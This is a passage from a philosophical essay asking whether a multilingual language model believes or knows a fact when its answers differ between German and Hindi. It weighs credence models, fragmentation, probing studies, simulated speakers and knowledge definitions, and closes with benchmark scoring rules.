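Adding the Hindi word for "yes" to the list of agreeing replies doesn't help, because the difference comes from the question. Letting the credence depend on the language of the question gives us Elga and Rayo's access table with a credence in each row, which is a way of stating the fragmentation account.

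Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that credences ought to meet, not as part of what a credence is. For example, they don't require a model to agree with "not $p$" exactly as strongly as it disagrees with $p$. They could therefore say that a model with different credences in German and Hindi has credences but is not fully rational. This seems fair, though it doesn't help someone who wants to know the model's one credence in P.

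The ratio also may not measure how strong a belief is. Hofweber and colleagues expect a stronger belief to be harder to give up, but Xu and colleagues found many answers that a model gave every time and then dropped under mild interference. A model can therefore have a ratio near 1 for a belief that it gives up easily.

### One credence with two thresholds

A more promising defence treats the credence as hidden and the answers as imperfect signs of it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number could predict a model's responses to many kinds of prompt. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment had turned out. For every case, they collected 16 responses,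 including a stated probability, bets at various odds and plain decisions. For a yes/no decision, their statistical model is:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

All 16 responses to a case share the same hidden credence $z$, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ between kinds of prompt. Together, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set a threshold, the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no.

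Smolin and Wilder inferred a credence from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, it put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable, and the credence needed for a yes varied with the framing. It was often higher for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief but translate them into answers inconsistently.

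Their prompts varied the kind of response, not the language, but a defender of credence could treat Hindi as one more framing. Suppose the bridge model has a credence of 0.6 in P and says yes 95% of the time in German (which is compatible with ten yeses out of ten) and 20% of the time in Hindi. With $\beta = 1$, its threshold is about 0.07 in German and 0.86 in Hindi, so it would say yes to almost anything in German and to very little in Hindi.

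This is a real alternative to fragments, and a tester can check it by asking about the other date. Since the bridge opened only once, the model's credence in 1912 can't be above 0.4. The same thresholds then give these predictions:

| Question | One credence, two thresholds | Two fragments |
|---|---|---|
| German, "Did the bridge open in 1912?" | Yes, up to 89% of the time | Usually no |
| Hindi, "Did the bridge open in 1912?" | Yes, at most 10% of the time | Usually yes |

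The answers to the open questions are evidence against the threshold explanation. If the model has more confidence in 1894 than in 1912, it should prefer 1894 in both languages, even if it is readier to say no in Hindi. Yet it names 1912 in seven of its ten Hindi answers. Thresholds explain the SWORD results better. Llama 3.1 8B called most Korean statements true and Qwen3 14B called most of them false, which is roughly what a low and a high threshold would produce.

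A single set of credences could also explain the model's answers if those credences are conditional on the language of the question. The model might have a credence of 1 in P given that someone asks in German and 0.2 given that someone asks in Hindi. If half of the questions come in each language, its overall credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. But the model would then have to treat the language of a question as strong evidence about when a bridge opened. If it answers, in both languages, that the date of a bridge doesn't depend on who asks, it lacks the belief that this explanation requires.

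The simplest test is to ask the model in each language how likely it is that the bridge opened in 1894. Two answers near 60% would support a middling credence, while 97% in German and 10% in Hindi would not. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of all the other responses together.

### What a belief inside a model would have to be like

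Anyone who says that the model has no beliefs needs a standard that it fails. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for one inside the model. They ask whether it internally marks sentences as true or false and uses these marks to work out what to write. On their view, a representation is like a belief to the degree that it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy. It is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as well-known facts.
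- Coherence. It roughly respects logic, so a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't change the mark.
- Uniformity. Researchers can decode it in the same way across subjects, for example for the sizes of numbers as well as the locations of cities.
- Use. The model relies on it. If researchers alter the internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

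High accuracy on one set of sentences does not show that a probe detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein note that probes by Azaria and Mitchell identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts, but scored only 40–60% once the set included sentences with "not". The probes had relied on something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

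Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along a direction found by a probe reliably changed their behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on a range of subjects also found directions that worked across subjects. This is weaker evidence than a probe trained on one subject working on all the others, but it is enough to make it hard to flatly deny that these models have beliefs.

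### Whether a signal of truth carries across languages

It is tempting to say that a model whose signal of truth doesn't carry from German to Hindi fails uniformity. In Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, however, uniformity concerns subjects, and the bridge is the same subject in both languages. A good translation is a rewording that keeps the meaning, so a change of verdict between languages counts first against coherence. The reason for requiring uniformity still applies to languages, since researchers want a method that they can use where they haven't tested it. Extending the criteria in this way separates several results that a tester could find for P:

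| Result of probing | Criterion it counts against | Description it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only a German-trained probe works in German, and only a Hindi-trained one in Hindi | Uniformity, extended to languages | The model tracks truth in a different form in each language |
| One probe works in both languages and classes P as true in German and false in Hindi | Coherence | Divided belief |
| One probe works in both languages and classes P as true in both, but the model says no in Hindi | Use | A belief that doesn't guide the Hindi answer |
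| No probe works in Hindi | Accuracy | No detectable belief in Hindi |

Only the last row supports the sceptic, and only for Hindi. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of them. They also hold that uniformity depends on the methods available. If researchers learned where the model's truth signal is located for each language, they could build a decoder that works for all of them.

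The available evidence suggests that such signals carry over between languages to some extent. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, gave three models with 7–8 billion weights passages and questions about them in English, Hindi and Hinglish, which mixes the two. The Hinglish kept the Hindi grammar but replaced up to about 40% of the content words with English ones. Singh trained probes on the models' internal states to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score, called AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Hinglish, probes trained on English scored 0.88–0.94 and probes trained on Hindi scored 0.94–0.99. Singh also cites Alvi and colleagues, who found strong transfer from English to French, Bangla and Amharic.

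There are reasons to be cautious about Singh's figures. The probes trained on English did better on Hinglish than on other English examples in all six comparisons (0.92 against 0.81 for Llama 3.1 at the end of its answer). A truth signal learned from English is unlikely to work better in a mixed language, so wrong answers in Hinglish may be easier to detect for some other reason. Right answers were also very rare. Mistral got only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions right, by a measure that compares the words of an answer with a reference answer. This measure would count a correct answer in English to a Hindi question as wrong. The models were also given a passage to read, so the results concern reading rather than stored facts like the date of the bridge.

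Testers should also probe more than one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classified simple facts almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Between the fourth and tenth layers, though, the same probes almost always labelled true negated sentences false and false ones true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. An early-layer result that looks like a reversed belief in Hindi could be a similar effect.

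### From unstable answers to no belief

A sceptic can argue, without relying on probes, that the two answers are what we should expect from a system that tracks text instead of the world. A model learns to predict text. If German texts give 1894 for this bridge, and Hindi texts about bridges tend to mention 1912, a good predictor will continue a German text with 1894 and a Hindi text with 1912.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining something false is no defect, and the internal states of such a model are defective only if they predict the text badly. The model doesn't have to be consistent either, because the text contradicts itself. But developers train most chatbots further, partly by rewarding truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues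 think this can make truth the standard for the internal states, which would make them beliefs. If trainers rewarded truth only in German, one could argue that the model has beliefs only in German, but this would be hard to maintain if the languages share most of the internal states that the training changed.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that what a system is trained to do doesn't determine how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, responds similarly to the claim that a model is "just" predicting tokens. We can describe almost any complex system at several levels, and describing human neurons doesn't show that people have no beliefs.

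Goldstein and Levinstein make the fullest case against the sceptic in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models meet conditions drawn from the main philosophical theories of representation. One condition is that internal states carry information about the world. Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its internal states classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Other conditions are that such states affect what the model does and that they emerge from a process of selection, which training provides.

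Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about belief in the full sense. They think it also requires stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Answers that change with the language don't settle this against the chatbot. The bridge model pursues the same goal in both languages, answering the question with a year, but it acts on different information in each. People also act on different information in different situations without ceasing to have minds.

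The instability is also limited. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared twelve open models on a translated test of truthfulness. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, but the differences were smaller than expected, and questions about universal knowledge carried over better than questions tied to a time or place. If we denied that a model has any beliefs because it gives two dates for one bridge, we couldn't explain this agreement across languages. It is more plausible that the model lacks only particular beliefs. If its Hindi answers about when the bridge opened follow no pattern, it has no belief in Hindi about the date, but that doesn't count against its beliefs about anything else.

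### Different speakers in different languages

Language models learn from text by many people and can write as many different speakers. Perhaps a German question leads the bridge model to simulate someone who knows the date, and a Hindi question leads it to simulate someone who thinks it was 1912. Each speaker could then be consistent, even though the two disagree.

Models can represent a view that they don't otherwise act on. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, report that when a capable model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red, it answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. They trace this to two separable mechanisms inside the model. But Anna is only someone the model describes. For there to be several believers, the speakers the model simulates must themselves believe things, at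 least in the sense of belief*.

Shevlin raises a difficulty for treating a chatbot as mere role-play. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intentions explain what the character does. If something like an actor is behind the Hindi speaker, it may believe the bridge opened in 1894 while playing someone who doesn't, so there would be one believer rather than two. A tester could ask in Hindi for the real date, regardless of what a typical Hindi speaker might say. If the model then answers 1894 without any hint about German sources, performance is a good explanation of its earlier answer. Shevlin also notes that models trained only on text drift between voices, while the assistants most people use are much steadier. So simulated speakers are a more natural explanation for the first kind of model than for the second.

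Smolin and Wilder ask whether a model's beliefs belong to the model itself, meaning the weights, to an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation, or to something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular persona. They had two models reason about a case five times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict what the model would do after another, but less well. This suggests that instances of one model share many beliefs but also come to differ in some.

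We can do a similar calculation for the bridge. The variance of the 20 yes/no answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Within German it is 0, and within Hindi it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for an average of 0.08. Language therefore accounts for the remaining 0.16, or two thirds of the total. This shows that the answers group by language, but not whether the groups are two believers or two fragments of one, because both would produce the same figure.

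Treating every instance as a separate believer removes the contradiction, but we would still have to explain why the ten German instances agree with each other and differ from the Hindi ones. The approach also fails if a model gives both dates within one conversation, 1894 in a German sentence and 1912 in a Hindi one, because only one instance is involved.

### One divided believer or two

Egan's account raises the question of how divided one subject can be. If two fragments had nothing in common and never affected each other, they would be as separate as two people, and calling them parts of one subject would explain nothing. Fragments could be this separate even if they shared one set of weights, because the same weights can produce any number of fictional characters.

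The reason to attribute the German and Hindi answers to one believer would be everything else the two speakers share. On ECLeKTic, when Gemini 2.5 Pro could give an obscure fact in the source language, it could usually give it in other languages too. Agreement on common facts is presumably higher. Two speakers who agree about nearly everything and have the same aims look more like one speaker with some gaps. The case for two believers would be stronger if the Hindi speaker differed from the German one in goals, tastes and ways of describing itself, together with the dates it gives.

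Another way to tell one divided believer from several is to see whether the model, when using one language, treats what it said in another as its own claim. Suppose it answers 1894 in German and the conversation then switches to Hindi. A single divided believer should treat that date as its own answer and either keep it or correct it, while a separate believer should treat it as someone else's claim. When Mizumoto and colleagues showed Copilot its own English and Japanese answers, it called them inconsistent. This suggests a single speaker, but only weakly, because chatbots readily accept a user's description of what they have done.

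The most direct test varies the speaker and the language separately. The tester asks the model in German how a historian from Delhi would answer, and in Hindi how an engineer from Berlin would answer. If the date depends on the speaker, so that the historian says 1912 in German and the engineer says 1894 in Hindi, different simulated speakers probably explain the original answers. If the date depends on the language, they probably don't. Mentioning Berlin may cue the model to use the German article, so the tester should include speakers with no connection to either country.

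Manev's experiment with Gemma 3 12B comes closest to this. When he told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from another country, its everyday choices changed much more than its answers to factual questions. The comparison is rough, because many of the factual questions had several right answers, and the speaker a model simulates on request may differ from the one it simulates when asked a question in another language. But the result gives some reason to doubt that models' factual answers differ between languages mainly because they simulate different speakers.

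## Whether the model knows the fact

The bridge did open in 1894, and the model presumably learned the date from a reliable German article. Truth and suitable grounds are therefore fairly easy to establish in this case. The harder requirement for knowledge is belief, and a short argument uses it to deny that the model knows P:

1. A subject that knows P believes P.
2. The bridge model is in between about P, so it isn't right to say that it believes P.
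3. So it isn't right to say that it knows P.

If it is indeterminate whether the model believes P, the first premise implies only that the model doesn't determinately know P. To conclude that it doesn't know P, we would have to treat "the model believes P" as false in every in-between case. Schwitzgebel offers this as an option for readers who want every statement to be either true or false, but he doesn't adopt it himself. The second premise is also open to doubt on the fragmentation account. By Lewis's looser standard, the model believes P because one of its fragments contains P.

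### Knowing without believing

Most epistemologists accept that knowing something requires believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, object that defenders of this claim rarely argue for it and mostly wait for someone to produce a convincing counterexample. Colin Radford proposed the best-known candidate in 1966. A student named Jean is sure he knows no English history. When asked for dates, he feels he is guessing but gets many right, including the death of Queen Elizabeth I in 1603. Radford thought it plausible that Jean knew she died that year without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge.

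Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel presented five such cases to passers-by on a university campus. Each person read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Character | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| A student who studied a date, panics in the exam and writes it down as a guess | 87% | 37% |
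| A professor who has seen proof that athletes are as able as other students, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| A woman who has just watched a film about aliens in taps, and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| A driver who read that his usual route is closed, but absent-mindedly takes it | 67% | 50% |
| A husband who has strong evidence of his wife's affair, but insists that she is faithful | 87% | 67% |

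They explain this pattern with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to act and think in certain ways. Someone can have the capacity to juggle six balls even if most attempts fail. Similarly, Schwitzgebel suggests that he may know the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou even if he usually stumbles when he tries to recall it. He also points out that the driver could naturally say afterwards both that he knew about the closure and that he forgot it.

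The idea behind these examples about people extends easily to the bridge model. The model has the capacity to give the right date in German, and to some extent in Hindi after the instruction to recall the German article. It can therefore know P even though its tendencies are too mixed for it to determinately believe P. But the capacity has to come from the right source. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel assume that the student writes 1603 because of a trace left by her studies. Likewise, the model's two affirmations in plain Hindi count as signs of knowledge only if the stored date produced them.

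The student is also a poor match for the eight Hindi denials, because she writes the right date. The husband is a closer match, because he rejects the truth outright and 87% of respondents still said he knew it. But the story gives other signs of his knowledge, such as his anxiety when his wife comes home late. Hindi answers that fit 1894 would be a similar sign in the model. For example, if it denied in Hindi that the bridge opened in 1894 but said in Hindi that the bridge had been open for 56 years in 1950, we would have a reason to say it knew the date.

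### The case for keeping the belief condition

In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) accept that the panicking student knows the date, but argue that she also believes it. On their view, the belief that matters for knowledge is information available to the mind, which people have even when they are asleep, rather than a conscious thought. Her panic masks this belief, much as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

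Rose and Schaffer repeated the survey and asked each person both whether the student knew the date and whether she believed it. Of 35 people, 18 said that she knew it but didn't believe it. They then explained in the question that she would count as believing it if she "still held the information in her mind even if she could not access it". Only 9 of 46 people now said that she knew it without believing it, and 28 said that she did both. Rose and Schaffer concede that people might treat this explanation as a stipulation about the word "believe". So in another version they left the belief question as it was, but added a classmate who sleeps through the exam, and first asked whether he believed the date. The result was similar: 10 of 53 people said that the student knew the date without believing it, and 25 said that she did both.

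In reply, *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't treat the belief condition as the default. The surveys show at least that the answer depends on what people take "believe" to mean. If belief requires only stored information, the bridge model believes P even while it denies P in Hindi, and the short argument that it doesn't know P fails at the second premise.

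It is less clear that the Hindi question masks a belief the way panic does. The student can recall the date once the panic passes. Hindi, however, is an ordinary language for a multilingual model, and we have no reason to treat only German as its normal condition. The model also gives a different date in Hindi, so it may have a second belief. Rose and Schaffer think the prejudiced professor has a lasting conflict between beliefs, and that such cases are unclear in every respect. When they replaced her with a professor who thinks it is Saturday but acts as if it were Wednesday, the largest group of respondents (37%) denied both knowledge and belief. The bridge model resembles the panicking student if its Hindi answer is a guess, and the second professor if it has also stored 1912.

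### Recalling a belief and forming one

Rose and Schaffer's notion of belief is so broad that an ordinary person has infinitely many beliefs, including truths of arithmetic the person has never considered. Robert Audi's 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* defines a dispositional belief more narrowly, as one that a person already has and only needs to recall, such as most people's belief about their own birthday. It distinguishes this from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. Few people have ever believed that 7,316 is greater than 52, but anyone who can count will believe it as soon as someone mentions it.

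If knowledge requires belief, a disposition to believe a fact isn't enough for knowing it. Someone who could work out a fact in a moment is in a good position to know it, but doesn't know it yet.

The bridge model affirms P more often in Hindi when told to recall the German article. If the instruction helps it retrieve the stored date, the model already had a dispositional belief that the plain question didn't bring out. Suppose another model has read only that the engineer retired in 1894, on the day the bridge opened. If it infers from this that the bridge opened in 1894, it previously had only a disposition to believe P. If the instruction only makes the bridge model more likely to say yes, the improvement isn't evidence of either state.

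How to interpret the results on reasoning by Calderon and colleagues depends on whether the model had encoded the fact. When reasoning recovers an encoded fact, the case often resembles a dispositional belief that the model needed a better search to retrieve. It is more natural to say that the model worked out the answer or guessed it if it hadn't encoded the fact.

Audi's distinction is less sharp for models than for people, because a model computes every answer from its weights, even one it has seen a thousand times. The best substitute is to ask whether the model can give the date at once, without deriving it from other facts. If it can, the answer is closer to recall. The distinction also doesn't remove the conflict between two stored dates. If the model has stored 1912 as its answer in Hindi, it has two dispositional beliefs, and recalling one after a cue leaves the other in place.

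### Knowing the date in German

The natural compromise is to say that the model knows P in German. The information in an access table can be false, so to get from information to knowledge, we have to add truth and suitable grounds:

$$S \text{ knows } P \text{ relative to } c \iff \begin{cases} P \text{ is true,} \\ P \text{ is available to } S \text{ in } c, \\ S \text{ has } P \text{ in } c \text{ from a suitable source.} \end{cases}$$

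Here $c$ is an elicitation condition. The bridge model knows P relative to questions in German, but not relative to plain questions in Hindi.

People's knowledge can depend on the circumstances. Someone may be able to type a door code on the keypad without being able to recite it. "Knows P in German" could likewise describe a kind of knowledge, though a critic could say it just means "answers correctly in German". Schwitzgebel's example of partial dispositions is a computer that is stable except when it has recently printed something. Calling the computer simply stable would be misleading, but "stable when it hasn't been printing" describes a real property, and the owner can use it to predict how the computer will behave on a flight, where it won't be printing.

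The qualified claim, that a model knows P relative to some elicitation condition, differs from a report of performance if it correctly predicts answers that nobody has collected yet. For this, the condition can't supply the fact, because any competent model "knows" P relative to having just read that P. The model also has to distinguish P from falsehoods in that condition, which Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to do with the Korean statements in the SWORD test. Finally, the model has to be able to use the information to answer more than one kind of question.

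The bridge model's answers to the open German question meet the first two restrictions. No one has yet tested whether the model would also use the date to work out the bridge's age, or to correct a text that says 1912. If it did, "knows P in German" would describe its state well, but if it could only repeat the date, the critic would be right.

### Whether the Hindi answer defeats the German one

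People can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Suppose you read in an article that a bridge opened in 1894, which is correct, and an engineer you trust then tells you it opened in 1912. Until you resolve the disagreement, you arguably no longer know the date. The same may happen if you learn that the article's writer often invents dates. Epistemologists call such information a defeater. The engineer's statement is evidence against the date itself, while the writer's record is a reason to doubt the article.

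On the unified picture, a model that believes the bridge opened in 1912 has that belief whenever it answers, including in German, so it would always have a reason to doubt 1894. On the fragmentation account, the 1912 date isn't available when the model answers in German, so it can't serve as a reason there. The model is like someone who has read the German article but has never opened the Hindi guidebook they own, which gives the wrong date.

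However, knowledge shouldn't be safe just because contrary evidence is out of reach. We sometimes hold people responsible for evidence they could easily have checked. The bridge model could check its Hindi answer, since a user can tell it in German to translate the question into Hindi and answer that too. Whether the Hindi answer would undermine its German knowledge depends on where the Hindi date came from. If the model learned 1912 from a Hindi text, it has something like conflicting testimony. If 1912 is a guess that fills a gap, it isn't evidence about the bridge, so it shouldn't outweigh a date from an article.

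Even if the false date was a guess, it could weaken the model's reason for trusting its own dates, because it shows that the model sometimes states false dates with confidence. But this affects the German answer only if the same unreliable method produced it.

### "Answering" or "answering in German"

Many philosophers think that a belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from a reliable method, one that usually produces true beliefs. Others require safety, meaning that the subject couldn't easily have formed a false belief by the same method. Whether a belief meets either requirement depends on how we describe the method.

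If we combine the yes/no and open questions, 19 of the model's 20 German answers are right (95%), compared with 3 of 20 in plain Hindi (15%). If $h$ is the share of questions that come in Hindi, the reliability of "answering" is:

$$0.95(1-h) + 0.15h = 0.95 - 0.8h$$

With equal numbers of questions in each language, the overall reliability is 55%. If knowledge required 90% reliability, the model could know the fact only if at most one question in 16 came in Hindi. This is strange, because the number of Hindi speakers using the model doesn't affect how it answers a question in German. If the method is "answering in German", its reliability is 95% regardless of how many questions come in Hindi.

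Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and some of them make it look more reliable than others. A description can be too narrow. A model that said 1894 for every bridge in the world would be perfectly reliable at "giving the date of this bridge in German". A broader description can also count against the German answer. According to figures from Bajpai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered only about 68.5% of the ECLeKTic questions correctly in the source language. If the bridge model were similar, "answering obscure questions in German" would be a fairly unreliable method too.

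Evidence about what happens inside the model could make the choice between counting one method and counting two less arbitrary. If the model retrieves 1894 in German but retrieves nothing in Hindi and guesses, it uses two different methods, and the Hindi errors don't count against the German answer. The same is true if it reads the dates from separate stores. The case for a single method is strongest if the model keeps both dates together and the language only selects one, because the same process would then produce both the Hindi errors and the German answers.

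Safety raises the further issue of what could easily have happened. In a museum where every visitor writes in German, a Hindi question is a remote possibility, so the model's belief is fairly safe on either description. On a website with visitors from many countries, the next question could easily have been in Hindi. The belief is then unsafe if the method is "answering" but still safe if it is "answering in German". (One of the ten open German answers was wrong. This threatens safety only if the model formed a false belief in that case, and not if the random draw of words merely produced a slip.)

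"Answering in German" is the better description when the language changes how the model arrives at its answers about many facts. In that case, the Hindi answers don't count against the model knowing the date when it answers in German, but they are a good reason not to say without qualification that it knows the date.

### Definitions of knowledge for language models

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, propose five definitions of knowledge for language models, each based on the work of a philosopher. They say that a model believes a proposition if it assigns high confidence to it compared with the alternatives. Their strictest definition adds coherence. A model believes⁺ $p$ if:

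1. it believes $p$;
2. it believes everything that follows from $p$;
3. it believes nothing that implies that $p$ is false.

Here are the five definitions, with the results of applying them to the bridge model:

| What the model needs in order to know $p$ | The bridge model and P |
|---|---|
| $p$ is true and the model believes⁺ $p$ | Fails if the Hindi answers count as beliefs, since 1912 implies that P is false |
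| $p$ is true, and the model believes it with a justification | Passes in German if researchers can trace the answer to the article |
| $p$ is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Depends on what the bank is |
| $p$ is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Passes in German if the answer comes from recall and not a guess, on one possible test |
| The model probably believes⁺ $p$ and the relevant propositions that follow from it, and these are true | Depends on whether Hindi questions are relevant |

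Fierro and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first and last definitions with Llama 3 8B, which answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals by the first definition, but it does by the last, because mammals usually don't lay eggs. The first definition seems too strict for anyone, since one mistake about eggs can rule out knowing that platypuses are mammals. Fierro and colleagues recommend against the definition based on a knowledge bank because its extreme form counts anything a model outputs as knowledge, so the bridge model would know both dates.

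They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The definitions based on justification and on aiming at the truth were the most widely accepted. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists were almost evenly divided (31% no, 34% yes). Both groups were more willing to say that models could know things in theory.

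The definitions don't specify whether confidence in one language is enough. Fierro and colleagues point out that much earlier research credited a model with a fact if it completed a single wording correctly. Calderon and colleagues' later definition is much stricter, because the model has to pass all four of their ordinary questions. A tester who wrote all four in German might conclude that the bridge model knows the date, while one who included a plain Hindi question would conclude that it doesn't. Anyone applying these definitions to a multilingual model therefore has to choose the languages first.

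### What each description implies

The following table applies the descriptions to the bridge model, assuming that the German article is a suitable source, that the German method is "answering in German", and that knowledge requires belief except where noted.

| Description of the model | Knows P | Knows P in German | Believes not-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments with separate storage: 1894 for German, 1912 for Hindi | Yes if one fragment is enough, no if all must agree | Yes | Yes, in Hindi |
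| Fragments with unequal access: 1894 stored once, Hindi answer a guess | Yes if stored information is enough | Yes | Only in the thin sense, if its other Hindi answers fit 1912 |
| In-between belief | Indeterminate, or yes if a capacity is enough | Yes, for most purposes | In between |
| Middling credence: 0.6 in both languages | No | No | No |
| No belief | No | No, it only answers correctly | No |
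| Several believers | No single answer | The German speaker does | The Hindi speaker does |

If the model has only a middling credence in P, it doesn't know P even in German, because a subject that is only 60% confident of a date doesn't believe it in the ordinary sense. If there are several believers, "the model" doesn't refer to a single subject that could know or fail to know P.

The claim that the model knows P in German holds in some form in four of the six rows. The claim that it knows P, without specifying a language, needs a further assumption in every row where it holds. So someone can say with some confidence that the model knows P in German, even if they haven't settled how it stores the date or whether its belief is fragmented or in between.

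### Three ways of scoring knowledge

A benchmark has to reduce answers in many languages to a score, and the choice of scoring rule favours some of these descriptions over others. Suppose we count a language as right if the model gives the right answer more than half the time. The bridge model then gets these scores on plain questions in German and Hindi:

| Rule | Score | Description it fits best |
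|---|---|---|
| Right in any language | 1 | Fragments, if one is enough for knowledge; unequal access to one stored fact; knowledge as a capacity |
| Right in every language | 0 | Fragments, if all must agree; full belief in a unified subject |
| Share of languages that are right | 0.5 | In-between belief, as a rough measure of how far the model matches the profile |

The first rule is too generous if a tester asks only once per language. On a test with four options and twelve languages, a model that guessed independently each time would be right in at least one language on $1 - 0.75^{12}$, or about 97%, of questions. The second rule is also too harsh in this case, because a model with an independent 95% chance of being right in each language would be right in all twelve on only $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%, of questions. Asking each question several times in each language reduces both problems.

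The share of languages in which a model answers correctly isn't a credence, because it depends on which languages the tester includes. It also doesn't distinguish a divided model from an unsure one. With one answer per language, a model that is always right in six languages and always wrong in six others scores 50%, and a model that is right half the time in all twelve gets the same score on average. The first may know the fact in six languages, while the second may not know it in any. To tell them apart, a benchmark has to collect several answers to each question and report each language separately.
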